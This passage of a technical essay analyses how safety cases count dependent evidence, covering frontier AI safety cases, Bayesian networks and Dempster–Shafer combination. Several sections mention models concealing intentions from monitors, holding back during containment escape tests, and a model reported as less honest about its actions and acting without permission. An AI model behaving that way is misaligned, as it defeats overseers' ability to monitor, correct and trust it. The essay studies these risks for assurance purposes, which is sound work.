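Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, the fact that two techniques share a failure mode does not establish how often they fail together. Both could struggle with sudden jumps in capability and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also left out safety evaluations, so their comparison covers methods of making a model safe and bears only indirectly on the evidence that it is safe.

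Goel and colleagues found some evidence that differences between models are useful. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and the strong model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

### How frontier safety cases treat dependence

Feakins and colleagues found that most published safety cases for frontier AI use words rather than numbers. Few of them therefore have a combined figure to inflate. They also criticise some of this work for splitting the argument into separate pieces, such as a safety case for pretraining alone, when the steps of development affect one another. Barrett and colleagues used numbers in their argument about taking a dangerous system offline, and acknowledged that three of its activities might share staff and a budget.

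OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its September guidelines group the technical safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for gaps in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

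The dissent seems the best place in this process to catch a common cause, because its author has no reason to accept the case's division into parts. The vetoes are useful too, but leaders who read the same document will all miss what it leaves out, so three approvals shouldn't count as three independent checks. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the guidelines but worried about their "enumeration pattern". Going through risks one by one does make it easy to overlook a cause that several of them share.

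The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, and not the model's later use. A mistake at that stage could affect every later safety case for the same model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. This is a sensible way to use layers of unequal strength, but some of the layers are still connected. Monitoring works better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning, so a model that has learned to conceal them weakens both the evidence of its alignment and the monitoring meant to protect against misalignment. OpenAI also tests containment by having its strongest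 models try to escape. If those models held back, the containment would look stronger than it was.

Two days before publishing that description, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo Research, one of the four, will examine these claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, such as working covertly against their developers.
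- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Two of these four claims depend on the last one. If the reasoning behind subversion were hard to detect, clean test results and clean records of internal use would be much less informative, because they might look the same whether or not the model was subversive. Detectability would therefore be better treated as a sideclaim of those two claims than as a separate leg. If all four claims were drawn as legs, an assessor who was 90% confident in each could multiply the doubts and report 99.99% confidence.

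Transluce, another assessor, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Weaver and colleagues would call this backing evidence, because it can make those tests more or less credible but can't support the safety claim without them.

The assessors will receive some of the same model versions, data and documents as OpenAI's researchers. They need this access to do the work, but a gap in the company's records could then mislead both groups. According to thezvi, the assessments are short pilots in which OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to, and three safety researchers it recently fired object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Whatever its motives, OpenAI's choice of what to show is a common cause for all four assessments.

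InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. For the first level, they would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes also become more similar as capability grows, so AI graders may get worse at catching errors as human monitoring gets harder. A developer therefore can't assume that the overlap measured for one model will be the same for its successor.

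None of these proposals, as described, includes a rule for estimating how often the parts of a case fail together. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a whole AI safety case, and the rates at which models make the same exam mistakes can't be used in its place. Any single number a developer gives for this dependence is a guess until somebody measures it.

### Evidence that caught what other evidence missed

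Some sources of evidence do fail for different reasons. A model that recognises artificial tests may behave differently during months of ordinary work, and researchers can use interpretability to look for signs of deception that never appear in the model's text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a practical example from that year. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, then paused access after they saw kinds of unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had not captured.

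In that case, internal use was a useful extra leg of the argument. The tests had missed the behaviour partly because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and internal use did not have that limitation. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the replay used the same incidents that had shaped the safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

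Tests can still reveal problems even though a model might recognise them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was less honest about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A bad result like this is more convincing than a good one, because a model that could recognise every test and adjust its behaviour would presumably have passed.

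METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and is another of OpenAI's four assessors, may come closer to measuring overlap. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. If METR finds enough of these failures, someone could count how many the tests missed, how many the monitors missed, and how many both missed, instead of assuming how much the misses overlap. The search could also find some failures that all of the developer's methods missed, which the developer's own list of past faults would leave out. METR will miss some failures too, and the result would describe only one training run at one company.

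## How Bayesian networks count dependent evidence as new

A Bayesian network can use an assessor's rough estimate of how often two kinds of evidence fail together, which simply multiplying doubts cannot do. Littlewood and Wright used a network to link testing and verification for this reason. But a network only accounts for dependence that somebody includes in it, and the common ways of turning a safety case into a network tend to leave that dependence out.

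### The parts of a network

A Bayesian network has a variable for each uncertain fact, such as whether a system is safe or passed a test. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first, which is called its parent. Each variable with parents has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents needs only a prior.

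The software multiplies one entry from each table to get the probability of any complete set of facts. To update on evidence, it discards every set that conflicts with what the assessor observed and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%.

In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow indicates independence, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) note in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a survey of twelve methods. If two test results have arrows from the system's safety but no other connection, the modeller has claimed that they are conditionally independent given whether the system is safe. The software doesn't require a justification for this claim, and a reviewer looking at the graph sees only the arrows that were drawn.

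### Five passes of one test

Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a system is safe, and a test passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, half of them safe, 450 safe systems and 150 unsafe ones would pass. The assessor's confidence after one pass is therefore 450 ÷ 600, or 75%.

The developer runs the test five times and the system passes every time. If the modeller enters five separate results, each connected only to the system's safety, the equal priors cancel and confidence is

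0.9⁵ ÷ (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 99.6%.

But all five runs used the same set-up, and there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw that makes every system pass. Perhaps the script never compares the outputs with the right answers. The modeller adds one variable for the set-up, with an arrow to each of the five results. To keep the comparison fair, each test should still pass 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones overall. A sound set-up must then pass 87.5% and 12.5% of them, because

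0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

The chance of n passes in a row is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875ⁿ for a safe system and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ for an unsafe one. For five passes these are 0.610 and 0.200, so confidence is 0.610 ÷ 0.810, or 75.3%.

| Passes in a row | Confidence, separate results | Confidence, shared set-up | Chance that the set-up is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 33% |
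| 2 | 90% | 79.3% | 39% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 78.5% | 43% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 77.0% | 46% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 75.3% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 67.2% | 66% |

Confidence peaks at two passes and then falls. Of the 1,000 systems, the flawed set-up tests 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones, and all 200 pass however often the developer repeats the test. The sound set-up tests 400 unsafe systems, of which 50 pass the first run and only about six also pass the second. Further runs can rule out only those six, because the 100 unsafe systems in the flawed set-up never fail. But the sound set-up also fails one safe system in eight on each run, so the total number of safe systems with a perfect record drops from 406 after two runs to 305 after five. A long unbroken record becomes more typical of a flawed set-up, which gives no information about the system, and confidence drifts back towards 50%.

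Confidence falls only because a sound set-up sometimes fails a safe system. If it never did, confidence would rise to 83% and stay there, still far below 99.6%.

Four passes and one failure give 99.7% confidence, compared with 75.3% for five passes, because the flawed set-up passes everything and a failure therefore proves that the set-up is sound. In the network without the set-up variable, the same failure wrongly lowers confidence, from 99.6% to 92.0%. Real flaws rarely make a set-up pass everything, but a developer can use the same idea by running the set-up on a system known to be unsafe. If that system fails, five passes by the real one justify more than 99.9% confidence.

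The network also needs a single set-up variable shared by all five tests. If the modeller gives each test its own box marked "set-up sound" and enters 80% in each, the tests are again independent, each passing 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and confidence goes back to 99.6%. The diagram would still look careful because it shows the doubt about the set-up five times.

### Networks copied from the argument

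In 2011 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a network that roughly mirrors the structure of the safety argument. As Graydon and Holloway describe it, experts rate each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale, and confidence in each claim is a weighted average of the items below it. In an example about an aircraft's airspeed probe, "Computation Correct" is the average of "Specification Correct" and "Proof Correct". A correct proof therefore raises the average by the same amount even if the specification is wrong.

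Bloomfield and Rushby object that such a network has the complexity of the Bayesian method without its main advantage, the ability to model dependencies among subclaims. Copying the diagram also reverses the arrows, so that they run from the evidence up to the claim instead of from the system's safety to the results, as in the five-test example. The items of evidence then have no common parent, so finding that one report is wrong leaves confidence in all the others unchanged, even if the same person wrote them.

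Repeating evidence makes an average look more certain, even though it doesn't raise the average. Each claim in this method has a bell-shaped distribution, and its variance includes a term equal to one divided by the sum of the weights. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example using mostly weights of 100. With that weight and a variance of 0.01 for each item, one item gives the claim a standard deviation of about 0.14, ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1. Ten items reduce it to about 0.045. The range of plausible values therefore shrinks by two thirds, even if the ten items are copies of one report and the assessor has learned nothing new.

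Zhao and colleagues use a fixed pattern instead. They rewrite the safety case as a series of arguments in the form devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates a claim from its grounds and from the rule that connects them, and then build the same small network for each argument. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) reports that the pattern covers six sources of uncertainty. A fixed pattern ensures that the modeller asks the same questions at every step. But if one laboratory supplied the evidence for two steps, the modeller would ask about its reliability twice and get two unconnected variables, which is the same mistake as in the example of the five set-up boxes.

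### Noisy-OR nodes

Hobbs and Lloyd suggested in 2012 that many steps in an argument could use a function called noisy-OR. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give a worked setting for it. The claim is that a complex algorithm is correct, and the evidence consists of test results and a formal proof. The assessor gives each item two figures: x, the confidence that the evidence itself is right, and v, how strongly it would support the claim if it is right. A third figure, k, is the confidence in the claim without any of this evidence. Then

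confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …

The assessor is 90% confident that the developer carried out and recorded the tests correctly, but gives the tests a strength of only 17% because no finite amount of testing is likely to cover all the algorithm's states. The proof, if correct, would settle the matter, so its strength is 100%, but confidence in it is 50% because no expert has checked it. With k at zero, the result is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5), or about 58%.

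Each extra parent with any support multiplies the remaining doubt by a number below one, so the calculated confidence can only rise. If k is zero and every strength is 100%, noisy-OR is the product of doubts. Suppose the developer splits the tests into ten reports and the assessor gives each one the original figures. Confidence rises from 58% to 90.5%, even though nobody has checked the proof. Without the proof, it would still be 81%, although the low strength was meant to reflect that testing couldn't establish the claim.

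Noisy-OR suits separate causes of one effect. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a patient who is in danger if a nurse gives the wrong drug or the wrong dose, and each extra cause adds to the danger. Ten test reports are results of one fact, whether the algorithm is correct, and not causes of it. The five-test network represents this better because its arrows run from the fact to the results.

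The approach also has a noisy-AND function for items that a claim needs together, so the modeller still has to choose whether to treat the items as a conjunction or as a set of argument legs.

### A lower limit that assumes independence

Nešić and colleagues avoid noisy-OR's upward drift by counting only the case in which everything holds. Their model gives a lower limit for belief in a conclusion. When the argument fits its inference rule, meaning the general rule that takes the reader from premises to conclusion, the limit is

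belief in the rule × belief in premise 1 × belief in premise 2 × …

The network's tables give the conclusion a probability of 1 if all the premises and the rule hold, and 0 otherwise. Adding doubtful premises therefore lowers the figure. In Nešić and colleagues' example, belief that a system is acceptably safe falls from 0.81 with two hazards to 0.56 after they add 18 more, each with its own evidence. Adding a leg to this model can't raise the calculated confidence, even when the leg is useful. They regard an unnecessary premise as a fallacy.

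They acknowledge that two premises may be dependent in general, but their formula treats premises as conditionally independent given the evidence. They justify this by saying that people who write safety cases usually treat premises as independent, and that the standards for drawing arguments forbid such dependencies or never use them. But the way people draw arguments gives no reason to think that the doubts in a real system are unrelated.

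Assuming independence makes the product too low when a single common cause lies behind all the doubts, as with the two subclaims that relied on one operating-system kernel. But if the doubts tend not to occur together, the product is too high to be a lower limit. With 20 premises at 98% each, the product is 67%, while the lowest possible figure is 60%.

The method of Nešić and colleagues could help with common causes because it requires the argument to state doubts about how the developer produced each item of evidence, such as whether the testing tool was qualified. If the argument's author writes one claim about the tool and refers every test to it, the converted network can have one variable for the tool, with arrows to all the steps that use those tests. The network would then count a doubt about the tool only once. This depends on the author having noticed that the tests share a tool.

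### What the argument diagram leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can derive a proper network from an argument automatically, because the argument doesn't contain the dependencies, so building the network takes what they call "a creative act". Their example is a claim that some software is correct, with three main subclaims: it passed its tests (97% confidence), the test oracle is correct (92%) and the specification is correct (99%). Averaging the three confidence levels gives 96%.

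The diagram shows three separate boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted their network from Littlewood and Wright's. It has arrows from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from both of those to the test result. The system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 50% if the specification is wrong. For the oracle, the chances are 95% and 2%. The table for the tests follows.

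| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System correct | passes 100% of the time | passes 50% |
| System incorrect | passes 5% | passes 30% |

With these figures, an incorrect system has a 14% chance of passing. If a modeller removes the arrow from the specification to the oracle but keeps the oracle's overall chance of being correct at 94%, the calculated chance falls by more than half, to 6.5%, which makes the test look better at catching incorrect systems. A program that converted the diagram would have no basis for drawing that arrow.

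Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their ordinary rules for most steps and a Bayesian network where the subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest that just drawing the network should reveal which steps these are. This is good advice for an assessor who already suspects a connection, but one who doesn't has no reason to draw the network and will apply the ordinary rule, which assumes independence.

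Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a third option, a separately justified theory for a particular combination of evidence. For example, engineers know that a demanding kind of unit testing detects certain classes of fault, and a theory might combine this testing with static analysis that detects others. Such a theory would replace the assumption of independence with knowledge of what each method finds. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine this theory but do not develop it.

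### Recording what the evidence shares

Some of the missing information exists outside the argument. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after someone discovered, once a safety case had been released, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but the argument was a tree, which has no links between items on different branches.

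Their solution is to label each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and the dates. They tried this on a safety case for a train control system with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. A program searched the labels for suspicious patterns and found that one approver, Jane Green, had signed off a 29-page verification report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program reduced confidence in everything she had approved, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%.

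This shows how much of the case rests on her work, which appeared in the tree as many separate items. It is not evidence that she was careless. A developer who learns this before release can ask a second person to check the reports. A modeller could also use the labels to build a better network, with one variable for each approver or machine and arrows to everything it affects.

Entering the labels by hand was tedious, although Hobbs and colleagues expect that a company's configuration control system could supply most of them. They also admit that the list of possible labels is endless, since it could include the supplier of each instrument and then the suppliers of that instrument's parts. Such records will seldom reveal a false belief that everybody on the project held.

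### Filling in the tables

A network that includes the right common causes still needs numbers for them. A variable with three yes-or-no parents has eight rows in its probability table, one with ten has 1,024, and one with twenty has more than a million. Noisy-OR and weighted averages fix in advance how the parents combine, so they need only one or two figures for each arrow, which is partly why they are popular.

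Many of the rows also need probabilities that are hard to estimate. Nešić and colleagues say it is at best difficult, and usually impossible, to estimate reliably how likely a conclusion is when one of its premises is false. In Hobbs and Lloyd's example, one row gives a 60% probability that the information needed to develop an application is available if the safety manual does not define the scope of the product. Graydon and Holloway could not tell what such entries meant and found no guidance on where the weights for the noisy functions should come from.

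Even careful authors make mistakes with these tables. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes the tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the developer tests only when the specification is highly testable, but the figures calculated from their printed table are about 14% and 8%. The published results fit an entry of about 86% for an incorrect system with a wrong oracle, where the table has 30%. The discrepancy is hard to notice in the final figures because confidence after a pass is 99.5% with the 86% entry and 99.8% with the 30% entry, although the doubt differs by a factor of more than two.

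Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked these numbers from the air and that the relationships between variables matter more than the values. That is reasonable for exploring an argument. In their example, requiring a testable specification helps whichever entry is used. But their point is less reassuring when a release decision depends on the result. Hobbs and colleagues similarly treat the inputs as starting points and look at ratios between results, and they warn that software can turn several rough estimates into a figure like 73.3662625%.

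The table below shows how much the estimated chance of a flawed set-up can matter in the five-test example. Only that estimate changes, and each test's overall pass rates stay the same.

| Chance of a flawed set-up | Confidence after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% |

To report 99% confidence, the assessor would have to put the chance of a flaw below about 0.4%, and five passes can't support a figure that low. A developer who wants a high confidence figure could include the set-up variable and enter 1%, but a reviewer could then ask where the 1% came from. Leaving the variable out gives the same result as entering 0%, but leaves no entry for the reviewer to question.

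## How Dempster–Shafer combination treats repeated evidence

An assessor using a Bayesian network has to assign a probability that a test set-up is flawed, even if they know nothing about the set-up. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the assessor leave some belief unassigned instead. Arthur Dempster developed the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Six of the twelve safety-case methods that Graydon and Holloway surveyed use this theory or a closely related one.

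### Belief for, against and uncommitted

The assessor divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the claim, its negation and an uncommitted remainder. In an example from *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013), a reviewer assigns 0.5 to part of an argument being sufficient for its purpose and 0.2 to it being insufficient, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in its sufficiency is then 0.5, and the plausibility, which is one minus the belief against, is 0.8.

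A probability of 50% could come from an assessor who has read strong evidence on both sides or from one who has read nothing. With Dempster–Shafer masses, the first might assign 0.45 for the claim, 0.45 against it and leave 0.1 uncommitted, while the second would leave all the mass uncommitted.

Dempster–Shafer combination can prevent the double counting of an assessor's starting belief, because a report that contains no information has no mass for or against the claim and changes nothing when it is combined with other reports. But the assessor has to base each report's masses on what that report adds, not on overall confidence in the claim.

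### Dempster's rule

Write f, a and u for the masses for the claim, against it and uncommitted. When two sources disagree, part of their combined mass supports a contradiction. This part is the conflict,

K = f₁a₂ + a₁f₂.

Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to one:

f = (f₁f₂ + f₁u₂ + u₁f₂) ÷ (1 − K)

a = (a₁a₂ + a₁u₂ + u₁a₂) ÷ (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ ÷ (1 − K)

The multiplications are valid only if the sources are distinct, meaning that whatever might make one uninformative is unrelated to whatever might make the other uninformative. A source of strength 0.6 is like a witness who has a 60% chance of knowing that the claim is true and a 40% chance of knowing nothing. The chance that two such witnesses both know nothing is 16% if they are unconnected, but still 40% if one only repeats what the other told him.

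When neither source has any mass against the claim, K is zero and the formula for belief becomes

f = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

This is the product of doubts, with uncommitted mass in the place of doubt.

### One source entered five times

Suppose a developer enters one supportive report of strength 0.6 five times, perhaps because five parts of the project cite it under different names. The uncommitted mass, which should represent ignorance, falls from 0.4 to 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and belief in the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.99, even though the repeated entries add no new information.

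The table also shows what happens when a separate source of the same strength contradicts the claim.

| Supporting entries | Belief, no contrary source | Belief, with contrary source | Mass against | Uncommitted | Conflict K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.677 | 0.194 | 0.129 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.088 | 0.058 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

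(The last three columns are for the case with the contrary source.)

With one supportive report and one objection, the evidence is balanced. With five copies of the supportive report, belief in the claim is about 0.975 and the objection has almost no weight, although it is as strong as before. The conflict, K, rises from 0.36 to 0.59, which should worry a reader, but it doesn't appear in the final masses because the rule divides it out. A reviewer can ask the developer to report K as well.

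### Three families of safety-case methods

In Ayoub and colleagues' method, a reviewer assigns masses to each item of evidence and then decides how the items relate to the claim. If each item supports the whole claim, the argument is "alternative" and Dempster's rule applies. If each covers a different part, the argument is "disjoint" and the method takes a weighted average. Two intermediate types are for items whose coverage partly overlaps and for an item whose coverage lies entirely within another's.

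In an example from Ayoub and colleagues, a fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could combine to cause a hazard, has masses of 0.7 for the claim and 0.1 against. A set of test results has 0.5 for and 0.2 against. The combined belief is 0.815 if the two are treated as alternative support, but 0.58 if they are treated as disjoint support with 60% of the weight on the tests. The reviewer chooses the type and the weights, and Ayoub and colleagues allow a reviewer who can't measure the common coverage to treat it as one of the two extremes.

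Unlike a common weakness, common coverage raises the calculated belief. Belief is about 0.59 if both items cover a tenth of the claim, and about 0.68 if both cover half of it. (The paper prints 0.7185 for the half, but its formula does not give that value.) The rise is reasonable when two methods check the same requirements and miss different faults. But if a reviewer notices that two reports describe the same tests and records this as a large overlap, the calculated belief will rise when it should fall.

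Ayoub and colleagues list the independence requirement among the main limitations of their method. They concede that the evidence in many safety arguments is not independent and leave the problem to future work.

Entering the same evidence repeatedly can outweigh a bad record in service. Graydon and Holloway added to the fault tree analysis and the tests an operating history in which the hazard occurred far more often than the claim allowed. They assigned this history 0.05 for the claim and 0.9 against it, and belief in the claim fell to 0.33. If the developer enters the fault tree analysis a second time, belief rises to 0.60, and with a third entry it rises to 0.82.

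In Cyra and Górski's method, the assessor rates a statement on a scale from "rejectable" to "acceptable" and rates confidence in that decision from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The rating "with high confidence acceptable" becomes a mass of 0.6 for the statement and none against it, before an adjustment they call scaling. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the method combines alternative arguments with a rule by Ronald Yager. This rule leaves conflicting mass uncommitted instead of dividing it out, so a contrary source of strength 0.6 keeps belief in the statement below 0.4, no matter how many copies of the supporting evidence the developer enters.

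When no source contradicts the others, Yager's rule gives the same result as Dempster's. Combining three copies of a "with high confidence acceptable" report gives a belief of 0.936. Without the scaling, as before, the nearest phrase on the scale is "for sure acceptable".

The analyst chooses the ratings, the type of each argument step and, where the premises cover different parts of a claim, their weights. Cyra and Górski set the scaling functions themselves, using the judgements of 31 Master's students. When these students assessed the same alternative argument twice, their confidence ratings typically differed by about one category. The experiment could measure how much a second argument raised the students' confidence, but not how often two arguments fail together. The papers didn't include the functions, so Graydon and Holloway needed access to Cyra and Górski's software to reproduce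 an example.

Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche allow no mass against a claim. They combine alternative support using noisy-OR, the function that Hobbs and Lloyd suggested for Bayesian networks, and reduce the support from each premise by a factor. The analyst has to supply these factors, and Graydon and Holloway again found no instructions for obtaining them. With every factor set to 0.8, five copies of the 0.6 report still produce a belief of 0.96. The calculation can't include a contrary test result as evidence against the claim, so somebody has to deal with it elsewhere.

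*Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from Guiochet's group, uses Dempster's rule to help develop further rules. Nešić and colleagues point out that this version accepts at most two premises in each argument, which limits how many beliefs one step combines, and they doubt that real safety cases could keep to the limit. Even if they did, the limit may not prevent repeated evidence from raising the calculated confidence, because the grouping of sources makes no difference under Dempster's rule. A developer who spread five copies over several two-premise steps would get the same 0.99.

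*Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a page from LAAS, the French laboratory where Guiochet works, distinguishes complementary premises from redundant ones. The word "redundant" is ambiguous, because a redundant pump is a useful backup to an engineer, while a redundant report in ordinary English is one that nobody needed. Only the backup can deserve credit for reducing doubt.

### Rules that give repetition less credit

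The next table compares five ways of combining the same evidence. The weighted average is the one Ayoub and colleagues use for disjoint arguments, with equal weights. The consensus rule comes from Audun Jøsang, and Duan and colleagues use it for safety cases. For sources that only support a claim, the consensus rule adds their ratios of belief to uncommitted mass.

| Rule | Five copies, no contrary source | One copy and a contrary source | Five copies and a contrary source |
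|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.990 | 0.375 | 0.975 |
| Yager | 0.990 | 0.24 | 0.396 |
| Jøsang's consensus | 0.882 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Weighted average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Denœux's cautious rule | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Only the cautious rule gives the copies no weight in either situation. Thierry Denœux proposed it in 2006 for sources that may not be distinct. It splits each source into a purely supportive part and a purely contrary part, which Dempster's rule would combine back into the original source. It then keeps only the strongest supportive part and the strongest contrary part from all the sources, and combines those two. The split requires every source to leave some mass uncommitted. If no source puts mass against the claim, the result is the belief from the strongest source.

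For the fault tree analysis and the tests, the cautious rule gives a belief of 0.68, compared with 0.815 from Dempster's rule. The cautious rule's result is slightly less than the 0.7 from the fault tree analysis alone, because the tests contain the stronger evidence against the claim.

The cautious rule can also discard support that is really new. Two unrelated methods of strength 0.6 should give a belief of 0.84, but the cautious rule gives 0.6, so a developer gets no credit for the second method and may decide not to pay for it. The rule also ignores extra evidence against the claim. If one source supports the claim and two unrelated sources contradict it, all with strength 0.6, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.19 in the claim, while the cautious rule gives 0.375, which is less cautious for a safety decision.

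An assessor can reduce these losses by grouping evidence that shares a source, then applying the cautious rule within each group and Dempster's rule between groups. Five copies of one report and one unrelated report would give 0.84. Somebody still has to decide which items belong together, and a developer who puts two copies of a report in separate groups will inflate the calculated confidence again.

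Discounting is a simpler remedy. If the assessor thinks a source is only 80% reliable, 80% of its mass stays where it was and the rest becomes uncommitted. This corrects for the weakness of a source but not for repetition, as the factor of 0.8 in the noisy-OR calculation showed. To bring the combined belief from five copies back to 0.6, the assessor would have to keep only about 28% of each copy's mass. If the five later turned out to be separate sources, the same discount would have reduced a justified belief of 0.99 to 0.6.

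The combined belief also depends on when the assessor applies the discount. Suppose five tests come from one laboratory. Each would deserve a belief of 0.75 if the laboratory were sound, and the assessor is 80% sure that it is. Discounting each test separately reduces each belief to 0.6 and gives a combined belief of 0.99. Combining the tests first and discounting the total once gives 0.80, and further tests from that laboratory cannot raise belief above 0.8. The single discount is right if a bad laboratory would make all five tests worthless. Separate discounts treat the tests as if they came from five unrelated laboratories, just as a Bayesian network does when a modeller draws the same set-up as five separate nodes.

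A third approach assigns a probability to the sources being copies of one another. It then weights the results for independence and complete overlap by their probabilities, as the milder calculation for testing and static analysis did. For the five entries of strength 0.6, a 50% chance that they are copies gives a belief of 0.79. This keeps some credit for sources that may be distinct, and a reviewer can see the assumption and question it. But a developer who needs a belief of 0.95 can get it by entering a chance of about 10%, and nothing in the five reports shows whether 10% is right.

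Developers could use surveys instead of making such choices themselves. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), also from Guiochet's group, used a survey of safety experts to estimate its confidence parameters. Experts with no stake in the project have less reason to prefer a high figure. They could still share a mistaken view of how well a technique works, so a record of which faults each method missed would be a better basis for a dependence parameter.

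### Whether the theory suits safety arguments

Supporters of these methods criticize the usual alternative, in which an expert reads the whole argument and forms an overall opinion. Wang and colleagues say this depends heavily on subjective expertise. Ayoub and colleagues argue that people reason badly about complex inferences from uncertain sources, so reviewers should judge the basic elements and a calculation should combine those judgments. They cite research in experimental psychology for the claim about human reasoning, but Graydon and Holloway traced it to a computer scientist's paper.

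Ayoub and colleagues also want reviewers to assess insufficiency as well as sufficiency, to counter the habit of looking only for support. In their example, the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, the builders and reviewers of the case took past success as a sign that the aircraft was safe and missed design flaws that led to the loss of a Nimrod in 2006. Asking for reasons on both sides seems useful whatever happens to the numbers afterwards. Uncommitted mass can be useful too. In Ayoub and colleagues' worked example, the argument doesn't address one of its three listed hazards, and the reviewer believes the list omits three more. Belief in the top claim is 0.169, with 0.809 uncommitted, so the developer can see that evidence is missing, not that the system has failed a test.

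Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods are plausible for judging how well an item of evidence supports a claim, but "an uncomfortable fit" for the argument above it, which consists of logical reasoning that they think belief masses represent poorly. In their view, using the methods means checking whether the argument is sound, weighing objections to it, and measuring its strength all at once. They prefer to resolve the objections and check the logic before they calculate anything. They also take the many competing combination rules as a sign that researchers haven't settled how to apply the theory.

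Resolving objections first would deal with the Nimrod problem and the bad operating history better than any of these rules, because a developer couldn't outweigh an objection by adding more support. But it does nothing about repeated support. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Ayoub and colleagues' results for alternative arguments are very different from their own, but the difference comes only from mass against the claim. For the fault tree analysis and the tests, the product of doubts gives 0.85 and Dempster's rule gives 0.815. Without such mass, the two rules are identical, so five copies of one report would also raise confidence to 99% in Bloomfield and Rushby's method, unless a reviewer rejected the claim that the copies were independent.

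Other researchers doubt the precision of the inputs. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* describes the numbers as often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and outlines a version of the theory without them. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2023) develop both a numerical formula and a qualitative alternative in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*. Verbal ratings can be ranked but not multiplied, so a rule that uses only their order can keep the stronger of two ratings but can't turn several ratings of "high" into "certain". Such a rule would have the same drawback as the cautious rule.

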